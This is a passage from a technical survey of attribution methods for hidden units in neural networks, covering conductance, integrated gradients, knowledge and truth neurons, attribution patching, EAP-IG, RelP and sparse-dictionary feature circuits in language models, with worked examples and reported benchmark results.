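1. On the straight path, xᵢ equals xᵢ′ + α(xᵢ − xᵢ′), so the factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is the rate dxᵢ/dα at which input i moves.
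2. The gradient ∂F/∂hⱼ is the same for every i. Moving the sum inside the integral and taking this gradient out of the sum gives ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × (Σᵢ ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ × dxᵢ/dα) dα.
3. By the chain rule, the expression in brackets is dhⱼ/dα, the rate at which the unit's own activation changes as the input moves.

The result no longer mentions individual inputs:

Cond(hⱼ) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × dhⱼ/dα dα

This is a path method applied to the hidden layer. The path is the curve the layer's activations trace as the input moves in a straight line. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) arrive at the same description in *Robust Attribution Regularization* and use it to train image classifiers whose attributions change less when someone slightly alters the image.

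In practice, a program feeds the network n evenly spaced inputs between x′ and x, and at each one multiplies the gradient by the change in activation since the previous input:

Cond(hⱼ) ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂hⱼ at step k) × (hⱼ at step k − hⱼ at step k − 1)

A forward pass computes the activations of all units at once, and a backward pass computes all their gradients at once. In the example, ten steps give 0.385 and 0.715, and a hundred steps give 0.338 and 0.672. With n steps, the two values add up to 1 + 1/n, which approaches 1 as n grows.

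The scores depend on the shape of the curve but not on the speed along it. If both units were x², they would still stay equal, the curve would be a straight line, and each would get 1/2. With h₁ = x and h₂ = x², the second unit rises mostly late, when h₁ is already large, so each increase in h₂ adds more to the product.

Real hidden layers change very unevenly. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) measures this in the image classifier Inception by darkening images and comparing each hidden layer with its state on the full image. For the deepest layer compared, which has 50,176 units, the paper reports that the cosine distance between the two states is below 0.01 once the brightness passes 60%. The activations change little after that point, so the last steps add little to the conductance unless the gradients there are very large.

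A hidden unit can also rise and fall again while the input moves steadily. Lundstrom and colleagues mention in passing that the path in the hidden layer may double back, which matters because their repair of the uniqueness proof excludes such paths. Suppose h₁ is 4x(1 − x) instead, and h₂ is x. As x goes from 0 to 1, h₁ climbs from 0 to 1 and returns to 0, and the output h₁h₂ is 0 at both ends. The conductances are −2/3 for h₁ and 2/3 for h₂. The activation of h₁ is the same at the input as at the baseline, and raising it never lowers the output. It still gets a large negative score because it rose while h₂ was small and fell while h₂ was large.

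### Moving a whole layer in a straight line

The alternative is to treat the hidden layer as if it were the input. Let G be the part of the network above the layer, h the layer's actual activations and h′ their baseline. The score is the ordinary integrated gradient of G:

(hⱼ − hⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

In the original example, both units equal α at every point of the line. The gradient with respect to each unit is the other unit's activation, which averages 1/2, so each unit scores 1/2. In the variant where h₁ rises and falls, both units score 0 because h₁ and the output stay at 0 along the whole line.

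These scores depend only on the upper layers and on where the activations start and end. Conductance also depends on how the lower layers produced the activations. If h₂ were x¹⁰ instead of x², the end points and the upper layers would be unchanged, so the straight layer path would still give 1/2 and 1/2, but the conductances would become 1/11 and 10/11. Conductance therefore better measures how a change in the input reached the output, while the straight layer path better measures how the upper layers use a given set of activations.

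The straight layer path also has the practical advantage of needing only baseline activations, not a baseline input, and these activations can be values that no input would produce. However, the points in between may be equally artificial. Halfway along the line both units are 0.5, but no input gives that pair, and x = 0.5 gives 0.5 and 0.25. At such points, the layers above receive combinations that the layers below never produce. The straight layer path also needs a separate set of passes for each layer, whereas moving the input yields scores for every layer in one run.

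### Moving one unit alone

Now hold every other unit in the layer at its actual activation and move only hⱼ, letting later layers respond. The formula is the same except that the gradient comes from different points:

(hⱼ − hⱼ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂G/∂hⱼ (hⱼ = hⱼ′ + α(hⱼ − hⱼ′), all others actual) dα

Only one variable changes, so the integrand, multiplied by the distance, is simply the rate at which the output changes along the path. The fundamental theorem of calculus then gives

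score of hⱼ = G(h) − G(h with hⱼ set to hⱼ′)

The right-hand side equals the effect of ablating the unit, which is the indirect effect defined earlier with the sign reversed. One extra forward pass, with the unit set to its baseline, gives this effect exactly, so estimating it by integration with twenty gradients only adds approximation error here.

Like ablation effects, the scores therefore need not sum to the change in output. For the product h₁h₂, they sum to 2. For F = min(h₁ + h₂, 1) with both units at 1, both scores are 0. The straight layer path instead gives each unit 1/2, because both contribute equally to the rise in F over the first half of the line. Dividing an output among redundant units requires moving them together.

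### Averaging the gradient without the movement

Klas Leino and colleagues proposed internal influence in 2018. It averages ∂F/∂hⱼ along the input path without multiplying by the change in the unit's activation. In the example, the averages of x² and x are 1/3 and 1/2.

Leaving out that factor makes the score depend on the scale at which a network stores a quantity. Suppose the second unit held 10x² and the next layer divided it by ten. The network would compute the same function, and the conductance would still be 2/3, but the internal influence would drop from 1/2 to 1/20.

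Internal influence can also have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example in which the output is the hidden unit h = −x. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. The gradient of the output with respect to the unit is 1 everywhere, so the internal influence is +1, while the conductance is −1. Internal influence is a reasonable measure of average sensitivity, but a contribution score must also reflect how far and in which direction the unit moved.

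### Early tests against ablation

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared these measures in 2018 on a version of Inception with 5,484 filters. A filter is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. For each of 100 ImageNet photographs, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted label. They repeated the procedure with the other measures. They also ran a similar test with 100 sentences on a small network that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the average correlation between each measure and the drop.

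| Measure | Image classifier | Review classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Internal influence gets the sign wrong more than half the time in the review classifier. Dhamdhere and colleagues say this happens because the numbers that represent the words are mostly negative, and internal influence leaves them out.

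Gradient times activation did best, but they argue that the test favours it artificially, because removing filters one at a time is close to computing a gradient in a single large step. The example of h₁h₂ supports this. At the actual input, gradient times activation gives 1 and 1, exactly the effects of removing each unit, while conductance gives 1/3 and 2/3. A measure that divides up the total cannot match single-unit ablations when the units interact. The correlation of 0.79 therefore doesn't refute conductance as a way of sharing credit, or do much to confirm it, although the test does show that raw activations and internal influence are poor guides.

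Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested removing several filters together. When they removed filters in order of conductance, it took an average of 3.7 filters to change the predicted label. Only three of the 100 images needed more than ten, and none needed more than 16. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the label for only five images. The researchers give no such figure for gradient times activation, which was the stronger competitor.

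They did include gradient times activation in a test without ablation. They chose filters by their average score on each of five labels, trained a simple classifier on only those filters, and repeated this for four sets of labels. With five filters, accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only 88% to 84%, a small gap given about 20 test images per label. This is the best evidence in their paper that averaging along a path adds something, at least for finding the few most informative filters.

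Conductance can also be restricted to part of the input. In a photograph of two traffic lights, Lundstrom and colleagues summed the formula only over the pixels around the right-hand light, which ranks neurons by the credit they pass to that region. Removing the top 1% of neurons in one layer by this ranking hardly changed the classifier's confidence (0.98 before, nearly 1 after), but it moved the credit in the image to the left-hand light. Removing the top 1% by ordinary conductance scattered the credit across the image. This was a single photograph, but ordinary conductance could not have separated the two lights. Over a whole test set, removing neurons in order of average conductance quickly destroyed accuracy in a convolutional layer of the same network, but the order made little difference in a later dense layer.

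### When integration makes little difference

Shrikumar and colleagues compared path integration with the rival method that takes the least computation, which multiplies the gradient at the actual input by the change in activation from the baseline. They used a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with a black image as the baseline input. In each of two layers, they reset the 10% of neurons whose activations had changed most, and compared the resulting change in output with the sum of those neurons' scores. With ten steps, path integration had an average error of 457.9 in the first layer and 255.5 in the second, compared with 457.3 and 255.3 for the single-gradient method. Using a hundred steps didn't help. DeepLIFT, an older technique, had an error of 145.7 in the second layer.

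Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from this near tie, because the plain gradient fails under saturation and they chose logits as the output partly to avoid it. The black baseline may also have contributed. In a network of ReLU units with small constant terms, halving an image's brightness roughly halves every activation but barely changes the gradients, so averaging the gradient along the path gives nearly the same result as computing it once at the original image.

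Single neurons in language models also behave almost linearly over moderate ranges. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) changed the activations of randomly chosen MLP neurons in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct one-word answer to a factual question. They counted a neuron as linear if shifts of up to 2 in either direction had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the change in probability. By this standard, 92–97% of neurons were linear in six of the seven models, and 65% in Qwen2.5-7B. Predictions of the change in probability became less accurate as they shifted more neurons together, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes stayed at 0.7 or above with 4,096 neurons and shifts of up to 0.5.

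For one neuron at a time, a single gradient is often enough, and we can check it by ablating the neuron. Integration is more likely to be worth the extra computation when many units change together by enough for their effects to interact.

Zhao and colleagues also compared integrated gradients with the slopes they had measured, and found correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. These correlations are weak evidence against the method, because an integrated gradient includes the size of the activation as a factor and a slope doesn't. The size of the ordinary gradient had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured slope, but its sign was often opposite, which is odd because the two must have the same sign in a nearly linear response. They correct the sign by multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation, which suggests that their experiment counted a shift as positive whenever it moved an activation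 away from zero.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known application of these formulas to language models is a search for the neurons behind individual facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored the MLP neurons at the position of the blank. Let P(v) be the probability of the correct word, Dublin, when a neuron has activation v, and let w be its actual activation. The score is

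Attr = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P′ is the slope of P. The baseline activation is zero, and they approximate the integral with 20 steps.

"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" combines about nine phrasings of each fact, because a high score on one prompt could reflect grammar or wording instead of the fact. For each phrasing, it selects the neurons that score at least a fifth of the maximum, then keeps those selected for about 70% or more of the phrasings. This leaves an average of 4.1 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, share an average of 1.2 of these neurons, and facts with different relations share almost none.

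Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct word by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation changed the probability by less than 2% in either test. Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts by altering the directions that knowledge neurons add to the residual stream, subtracting the vector for the old answer and adding eight times the vector for a new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. An open-source replication, *knowledge neurons*, obtained similar results and extended the method to GPT-style models, although suppressing the neurons affected unrelated facts somewhat more than in the original.

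Dai and colleagues' program almost certainly scaled all the neurons of a layer at once, although the printed formula scales one neuron and holds the rest fixed. The reported running time of 13.3 seconds per fact is hard to reconcile with that formula. The model has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so with 20 steps and nine prompts, scaling the neurons one at a time would require about 6.6 million gradients, or half a million per second. Scaling a whole layer together requires 12 × 20 × 9 = 2,160 gradients, or about 160 per second. If so, the scores are those of the straight layer path. A layer's scores then add up to the probability lost when all of its neurons at the blank are set to zero, and a neuron can receive credit even if others would make up for its loss. Under the printed formula, each score would instead be exactly the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, and the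 suppression experiment would be nearly circular, since it would remove neurons whose removal was already known to lower the probability.

Later work has varied the method. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) starts the path from a chosen baseline value instead of zero. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* distinguishes "value neurons", which contribute directly to the prediction, from "query neurons", which activate the value neurons. A gradient can credit both kinds for the same part of the output, because the effect of a query neuron passes through the value neurons above it.

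### Does a high score locate a fact?

Dai and colleagues hypothesised that the model stores facts in its MLPs and expresses them through knowledge neurons. The small number of neurons per fact only weakly supports this, because their procedure fixes it in advance. They raised or lowered the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons for each relation was between two and five.

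Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same scoring method to grammar. They used sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" must agree with the noun that follows, as in "those horses". In BERT, one neuron scored highly for both singular words and another for both plural words. Suppressing these neurons changed the probabilities of singular and plural words. Grammatical number is not a fact about the world, but by the method's criteria it is at least as localised as a fact such as the capital of Ireland. Finding a few high-scoring neurons therefore doesn't show that a model has a special store for facts.

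Niu and colleagues also found that changing the activations of knowledge neurons shifts probabilities but has only a limited effect on which word the model chooses. The original figures are consistent with this. For example, a 29% reduction would lower the correct word's probability from 0.80 to 0.57, which is still higher than any other word's. They conclude that the thesis is "at best, an oversimplification" and that MLPs store patterns of word use, which can respond to superficial cues such as how often words occur together.

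Part of their argument is about ROME, a different editing method that locates facts with causal mediation instead of gradients and then changes MLP weights. They propose that if an edit changes a piece of knowledge, its effects should carry over to equivalent statements. A model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, and a change to what dentists do about toothache should also apply to tooth pain. ROME's edits failed both tests. This is strong evidence that such edits do not rewrite a belief, but it is less direct evidence about the attribution scores, because a neuron can contribute a great deal to the probability of "Dublin" after one kind of prompt without storing anything the model uses elsewhere.

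Most of the neurons' total effect on an answer can lie outside the few that score highest, though those few may still be worth studying. When Zhao and colleagues ranked all neurons by their estimated effect on an answer, the running total grew steadily until it included nearly every neuron. In random samples, increasing a neuron's activation raised the probability of the correct word for about half of the neurons and lowered it for the other half.

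### Truth neurons

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that support correct answers in general instead of particular facts. They tested six open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Each question had one true and one false answer, labelled A and B in random order. For every neuron, they subtracted the integrated gradient for the false answer's letter from the one for the true answer's letter. If a neuron merely makes the model more likely to choose A, these differences cancel out over many questions. They selected neurons on one half of the questions and tested on the other half whether the average difference was above zero, so that chance patterns in the first half would not count as evidence.

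Their formula is ambiguous in the same way as Dai and colleagues' formula. The text describes a path from a baseline input to the actual input, which would make the score a conductance, but in the equation the activation of one neuron moves in a straight line between its values on those two inputs. If the other neurons keep their actual values, the score is the effect of resetting that neuron to its baseline value. If they move too, the score is the neuron's share of the layer's total.

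Suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy in all six models, and suppressing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. These are the results for three of the models.

| Model | Neurons | Accuracy before | Random neurons suppressed | Selected neurons suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% |

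The effect in Llama is large for only 37 neurons, so the units selected by the scores clearly matter for this task. It is less certain that they matter for truth. Random guessing would be right half the time, so an accuracy of 43% means the model either began choosing false answers more often than true ones or sometimes failed to give a usable letter. Li, Cao and colleagues noticed that suppressing too many neurons damages a model's ability to follow instructions, so they set the selection threshold by hand for each model.

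They also tested the neurons on TriviaQA, general knowledge questions that they converted into choices between two answers, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options. Suppressing the neurons lowered Llama's accuracy from 70% to 62% on TriviaQA and from 61% to 54% on MMLU. In OLMo-2-7B, suppression hardly affected TruthfulQA or TriviaQA but reduced accuracy on MMLU from 51% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Damage to the model's handling of four-option questions would explain that pattern better than a loss of truthfulness. The model answers all three tests with a letter, so none of them can distinguish neurons that track whether a statement is true from neurons that help the model use what it knows to choose the right option.

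## Scoring dictionary features and neurons in language models

Work on knowledge neurons looked for the units responsible for one fact at one position. Many researchers now look for a circuit, a small set of units across all layers that is enough to produce a given behaviour. They score every unit, keep those with the highest scores, and test how well the model performs with only those units working normally. The units may be neurons, dictionary features or whole blocks, and researchers have several competing ways to compute the scores.

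### One gradient times a difference

Many of these studies use agreement between subject and verb. After "The teacher", a model should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Marks and colleagues take the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is" as the output m. A unit's indirect effect on the first sentence is the change in m when the unit takes the value a′ that it has on the second. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2022, is the one-gradient estimate of this change described earlier:

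(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a

where a is the unit's activation on the first sentence and the gradient also comes from that sentence.

Marks and colleagues checked these estimates against the exact effects for 30 sentences in Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. The estimates were close for most dictionary features and error terms, but too low in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream, where a change still has to pass through nearly all of the model's nonlinear steps.

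The estimates can be far worse when the unit is a whole vector. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested attribution patching on 100 pairs of sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". The second sentence of each pair swaps the names. For the MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the estimates had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.006). The paper cites Nanda, who attributes similar failures in the residual stream to the large size of its vectors and to the normalisation applied to them, which is far from linear.

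### Ten gradients for each layer

Marks and colleagues improve the estimate by averaging the gradient at ten points between a′ and a. The points lie 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the way from a′, so this is the near-end rule described earlier. It made the estimates for the early layers much more accurate. (Their printed formula adds the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which is presumably a slip.)

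The amount of computation now grows with the model's depth. Suppose a program sets the residual-stream features of layer 2 halfway between their two values. The model computes the features of layer 3 from them. If the program also sets layer 3's features to their own halfway values, it overwrites what the model computed from layer 2, and the gradient no longer includes layer 2's influence through layer 3. Each stage of the computation therefore needs its own ten runs. In Pythia-70M, a layer's attention and MLP outputs don't depend on each other, so each of the six layers has two stages, and the initial token vectors add one more. That makes 13 stages and 130 backward passes, compared with one for attribution patching. Marks and colleagues accept the extra computation because their models are small.

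The same ten runs can score thousands of features in a stage only if all the features move together. Moving them together follows the straight layer path from the previous section, so the scores divide the layer's joint effect among the features. They match each feature's individual indirect effect only if the features interact weakly.

### Moving the input instead

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, avoid the dependence on depth with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). The method scores edges, the connections through which one attention head or MLP feeds another; GPT-2 Small has 32,491 of them. It mixes the token vectors of the two sentences in five proportions, runs the model normally on each mixture, and collects the gradients for all layers at once. An edge's score is the average gradient at the receiving end times the total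 difference in the sending unit's output between the two sentences.

EAP-IG resembles conductance, but Arora and colleagues point out that conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step, whereas EAP-IG averages the gradients and then multiplies by the total change. In the earlier network with output h₁h₂, EAP-IG gives the units the same scores as internal influence, and these scores add up to 5/6 instead of 1. EAP-IG and conductance agree when activations change at a constant rate along the path.

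Mixing the inputs also solves a problem with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a popular measure of output. It measures how far the model's whole probability distribution has moved from the distribution on the original sentence, so it suits any task. At the original sentence, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives every unit a score of zero. The gradients at the mixed inputs are generally not zero.

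Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still performs the task when every edge outside the circuit carries its activation from the other sentence. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, circuits chosen with EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those chosen with a single gradient, and on many they were more faithful. Choosing edges by their exact effects sometimes worked better than either. They report that the layer-by-layer method of Marks and colleagues performs about as well as EAP-IG but takes longer. They also found that a circuit can share most of its components with a known circuit and still be unfaithful, so measuring overlap is a poor substitute for testing whether the model still performs the task.

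### Features and the error term

Marks and colleagues score dictionary features by putting the dictionary's sum in place of the activation vector x, as described earlier. Raising a feature's activation f slightly then moves x along the feature's direction v, so

∂m/∂f = g · v

where g is the gradient of m with respect to x, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. The program has to treat the error term as a constant. If it computes the error as x minus the reconstruction and lets gradients flow through the subtraction, raising f by 1 adds v to the reconstruction and subtracts v from the error. Then x doesn't move, and every feature gets a gradient of zero.

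Now let all the features of a layer and its error term move together from their baseline values to their actual values. Their sum moves in a straight line from x′ to x whatever dictionary we use, so the average gradient ḡ along the path doesn't depend on the dictionary. The scores are

feature i: (fᵢ − fᵢ′) × (ḡ · vᵢ)

error term: (ε − ε′) · ḡ

The scores of the features and the error term add up to (x − x′) · ḡ, which is the layer's whole effect. The dictionary only determines how to divide this total, and the error term accounts for whatever the features miss.

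The error's share of the credit can be large even when the error is small. Suppose x changes by (3, 0.5) and the average gradient is (0.1, 2), so the total effect is 0.3 + 1 = 1.3. If the features reproduce the change of 3 but miss the change of 0.5, the error is less than 3% of the squared length of the change but receives 77% of the credit. Marks and colleagues noticed that the error terms generally had a smaller share of the effect with better dictionaries, and they suggest using this share to measure a dictionary's quality.

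Most features are inactive on any given input. With a baseline of zero, an inactive feature scores zero because its activation doesn't change along the path. If the baseline is a second sentence, the feature gets a score when it is active in that sentence, and the score measures what its absence from the input contributes. For example, a feature for plural nouns can receive credit for the "is" after "The teacher" when the baseline is "The teachers". The path between two sentences also passes through unusual combinations of features. If each sentence activates 16 features and they have none in common, 32 features are active at half strength halfway along the path.

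### How many features, how many neurons

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits by setting every unit outside the circuit to its average value and measuring how much of the preference for the correct verb remained. Their faithfulness score is 0 for the model with every unit at its average and 1 for the intact model. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 features and error terms recovered most of the preference, whereas recovering half of it took about 1,500 neurons.

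They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because an error term counts as one unit although it is a vector of 512 numbers. Removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged the model's performance, while removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Their tests also left the first two layers intact, because units there tend to respond to particular words, and the test sentences didn't always contain the words from the sentences used to find the circuit.

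A circuit small enough for a person to read explains much less. For sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", a hand-annotated circuit of 86 features and error terms recovered 21% of the preference. However, the features are easier to interpret than neurons. Machine learning researchers rated interpretability from 0 to 100, giving random neurons an average of 33, random features 53, and the features with the largest effects on this task 62.

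The scores also helped repair a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. A person inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those that had nothing to do with the job. On data balanced for gender, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5% without retraining. This is good evidence that the scores pick out features that influence the output, and that a person can often tell what those features represent.

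Arora and colleagues argue that Marks and colleagues compared features with the wrong neurons. The neurons in that comparison were coordinates of the residual stream and of the vectors that attention and MLP blocks add to it. Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B and included MLP activations, the values of the MLP neurons. Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP output coordinates, and two Gemma 2 models showed the same pattern. They propose that this is because MLP activations, unlike the output coordinates, have preferred axes.

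With integrated gradients, dictionary features still formed somewhat smaller circuits than MLP neurons. That gap closed when Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs a single backward pass. About 200 neurons then recovered nearly the whole preference, and removing them left almost none of it. We can't compare these 200 neurons directly with the 100 features in Pythia-70M, because the models and dictionaries differ. But much of the original difference between 100 features and 1,500 neurons clearly came from the choice of neurons.

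*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks and five models, and its results also give reason for scepticism about dictionaries. One part tests whether a method can find where a model's activations carry a variable that the task depends on. On this test, SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the activation vector, and a supervised method did best.

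Neurons can also be interpretable. Arora and colleagues asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and kept the 257 neurons that each contributed at least 0.5% of the output being explained. They identified 23 of these with meaningful descriptions, in groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 usually switched the model's answer from the capital to the state. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

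### When the path changes which features are active

A TopK dictionary computes a preliminary value for every feature, keeps the k largest positive values as activations, and sets the rest to zero. Suppose k is 2 and three features have preliminary values of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49. If a change in an earlier layer lowers the second value by 0.02, the second activation drops from 0.50 to 0 and the third jumps from 0 to 0.49. A gradient computed before the change predicts a drop of 0.02 for the second feature and no change for the third.

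Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often changing one feature changes which features the next layer's dictionary selects. The study used published dictionaries for small Pythia models. Those for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. Setting one active feature to zero changed the selection in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Reducing the feature by a tenth changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

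When zeroing a feature changed which features were selected, those that entered or left the selection accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the next layer's activations. In a pair of dictionaries that keep every positive value, features that crossed zero accounted for only 5%, because their activations pass through zero smoothly instead of jumping.

Integrating the gradient of a feature's activation doesn't solve this problem, because completeness requires the quantity we explain to change continuously along the path. A feature's gradient is zero until the feature enters the selection. It enters at a single point, where its activation jumps, so the average gradient leaves out the jump however many steps we take.

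Li remedies this by predicting the change in every preliminary value, including those of inactive features, and then selecting the k largest again. On the main pair of Pythia-70M dictionaries, this reduced the median error after zeroing one feature from 74% to 12% of the size of the true change. When all 16 active features were zeroed together, a single gradient was off by 67% with the new selection and 63% without it. Integrating the preliminary values along the path and then selecting again kept the error to 12% or less, so integration is worth the extra computation here.

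These jumps matter more for scores of one feature's effect on another than for scores of a feature's effect on the model's output. When two nearly tied features swap places, the dictionary's reconstruction jumps, but the error term jumps by the opposite amount, so the activation vector hardly moves. Li tested this by writing the predicted activations back into the model while keeping the old error term. The predictions with the new selection were much closer to the true activations but gave worse estimates of the change in the model's preference for the correct verb. Their average error was 0.285 logits, compared with 0.146 for the predictions without the new selection and 0.237 for assuming no change at all.

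Near ties also make explanations depend on how the dictionary was trained. Li trained several dictionaries from different random starting points and compared the effects of features on one another. Combinations of one dictionary's features reproduced 85% of another's pattern of effects when all features were available, but only 47% when they had to come from the features selected on a given input. Adding back the 10% of unselected features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the difference. A list of active features can therefore omit others that are almost as relevant and would have appeared if training had started differently.

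### RelP, a rival that needs one backward pass

RelP (relevance patching) takes its gradients from a simplified copy of the model that produces the same output on the given input. The copy treats the divisor in each normalisation step, the attention weights, and a multiplier inside the MLP's nonlinear function as constants, fixed at their values on that input.

In Llama models, this function is x × σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope is 1.09, so slope times activation gives 2.18, which is too high. If we hold σ(x) at 0.88, as RelP does, the slope is also 0.88, and multiplying it by 2 gives 1.76. Integrating the true slope from 0 to 2 gives the same result, but RelP needs no integration. But the match depends on starting from zero. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the output rises by 1.03. RelP gives 0.88, which is less accurate than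 the 1.09 given by the true slope at x = 2.

The only nonlinearity left in the copy is the product of two weighted sums inside each MLP. For the product of 2 and 3, gradient times value gives each factor a score of 6, and the total of 12 is twice the output. The half rule divides both scores by two. Arora and colleagues prove that with this correction the total score stays the same from layer to layer, so RelP satisfies completeness when the baseline is zero.

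But the half rule is a convention, and its scores depend on how a network groups its multiplications. For the earlier example x₁²x₂ at (2, 3), computing (x₁ × x₁) × x₂ gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 6 and 6, while computing x₁ × (x₁ × x₂) gives 9 and 3. Integrated gradients give 8 and 4 in both cases. RelP's rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sundararajan and colleagues criticised for this kind of dependence. Treating the attention weights as constants also means a unit gets no credit for changing which words the model attends to.

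RelP nevertheless estimates the exact effects well in the tests so far. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the exact effects, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. RelP improved on attribution patching across eight models, mainly for MLP outputs and the residual stream and less for attention outputs. In Pythia-70M, its feature circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and its neuron circuits were more faithful.

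Arora and colleagues also ran RelP on the part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that tests circuits. The units are attention heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. The score is the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. ARC is a set of science exam questions.

| Method | Naming the recipient | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average |
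|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| IG on activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best attribution method on the benchmark, but it only ties with plain attribution patching. Both versions of integrated gradients did worse on average than a single gradient. This is compatible with the failure in GPT-2 Large, because the correlation there depends on effect sizes, while a circuit depends mostly on which edges rank highest, and the two tests use different models. At least in Llama 3.1, integration had no clear benefit for choosing connections between large blocks.

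### How far the methods agree

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied agreement in Pythia-1B with sentences such as "The key to the cabinet". They ranked individual MLP neurons once with RelP and once with eight-step integrated gradients, and the two lists shared 44 of their top 50 neurons. The final circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head, and all 18 neurons were among the top 35 in both lists.

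Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found much weaker agreement between RelP and EAP-IG. They used six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example they took the highest-scoring 10% of neurons, and a task's circuit consisted of the neurons that appeared in at least half of these sets. Of all the neurons in either method's circuit for the same task, only about 16% were in both. For attention heads and MLP blocks, the two methods' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36.

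Much of the difference probably comes from how far down the ranking the comparison goes. Yao and colleagues compared 50 neurons, chosen by their average scores over 400 pairs of very similar sentences. The models in the other study have at least 229,376 neurons, so the top 10% includes more than 22,000, most of which may have scores too small to rank reliably. Another check by Yao and colleagues supports this explanation. When they computed the RelP scores with and without the influence that passes through other MLPs, the two rankings shared 42 of the top 50 neurons but only 356 of the top 1,024. The highest scores are therefore much more reliable than the lower ones.

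The important neurons also varied from one example to the next. In the study by Li and Subramani, a task's circuit contained only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on a typical example. Even so, removing it lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. By contrast, the same heads and MLP blocks recurred across examples, but removing a task's circuit of these components lowered accuracy on that task about as much as removing another task's. In Gemma-2-2B, dictionary features were about as task-specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across examples.

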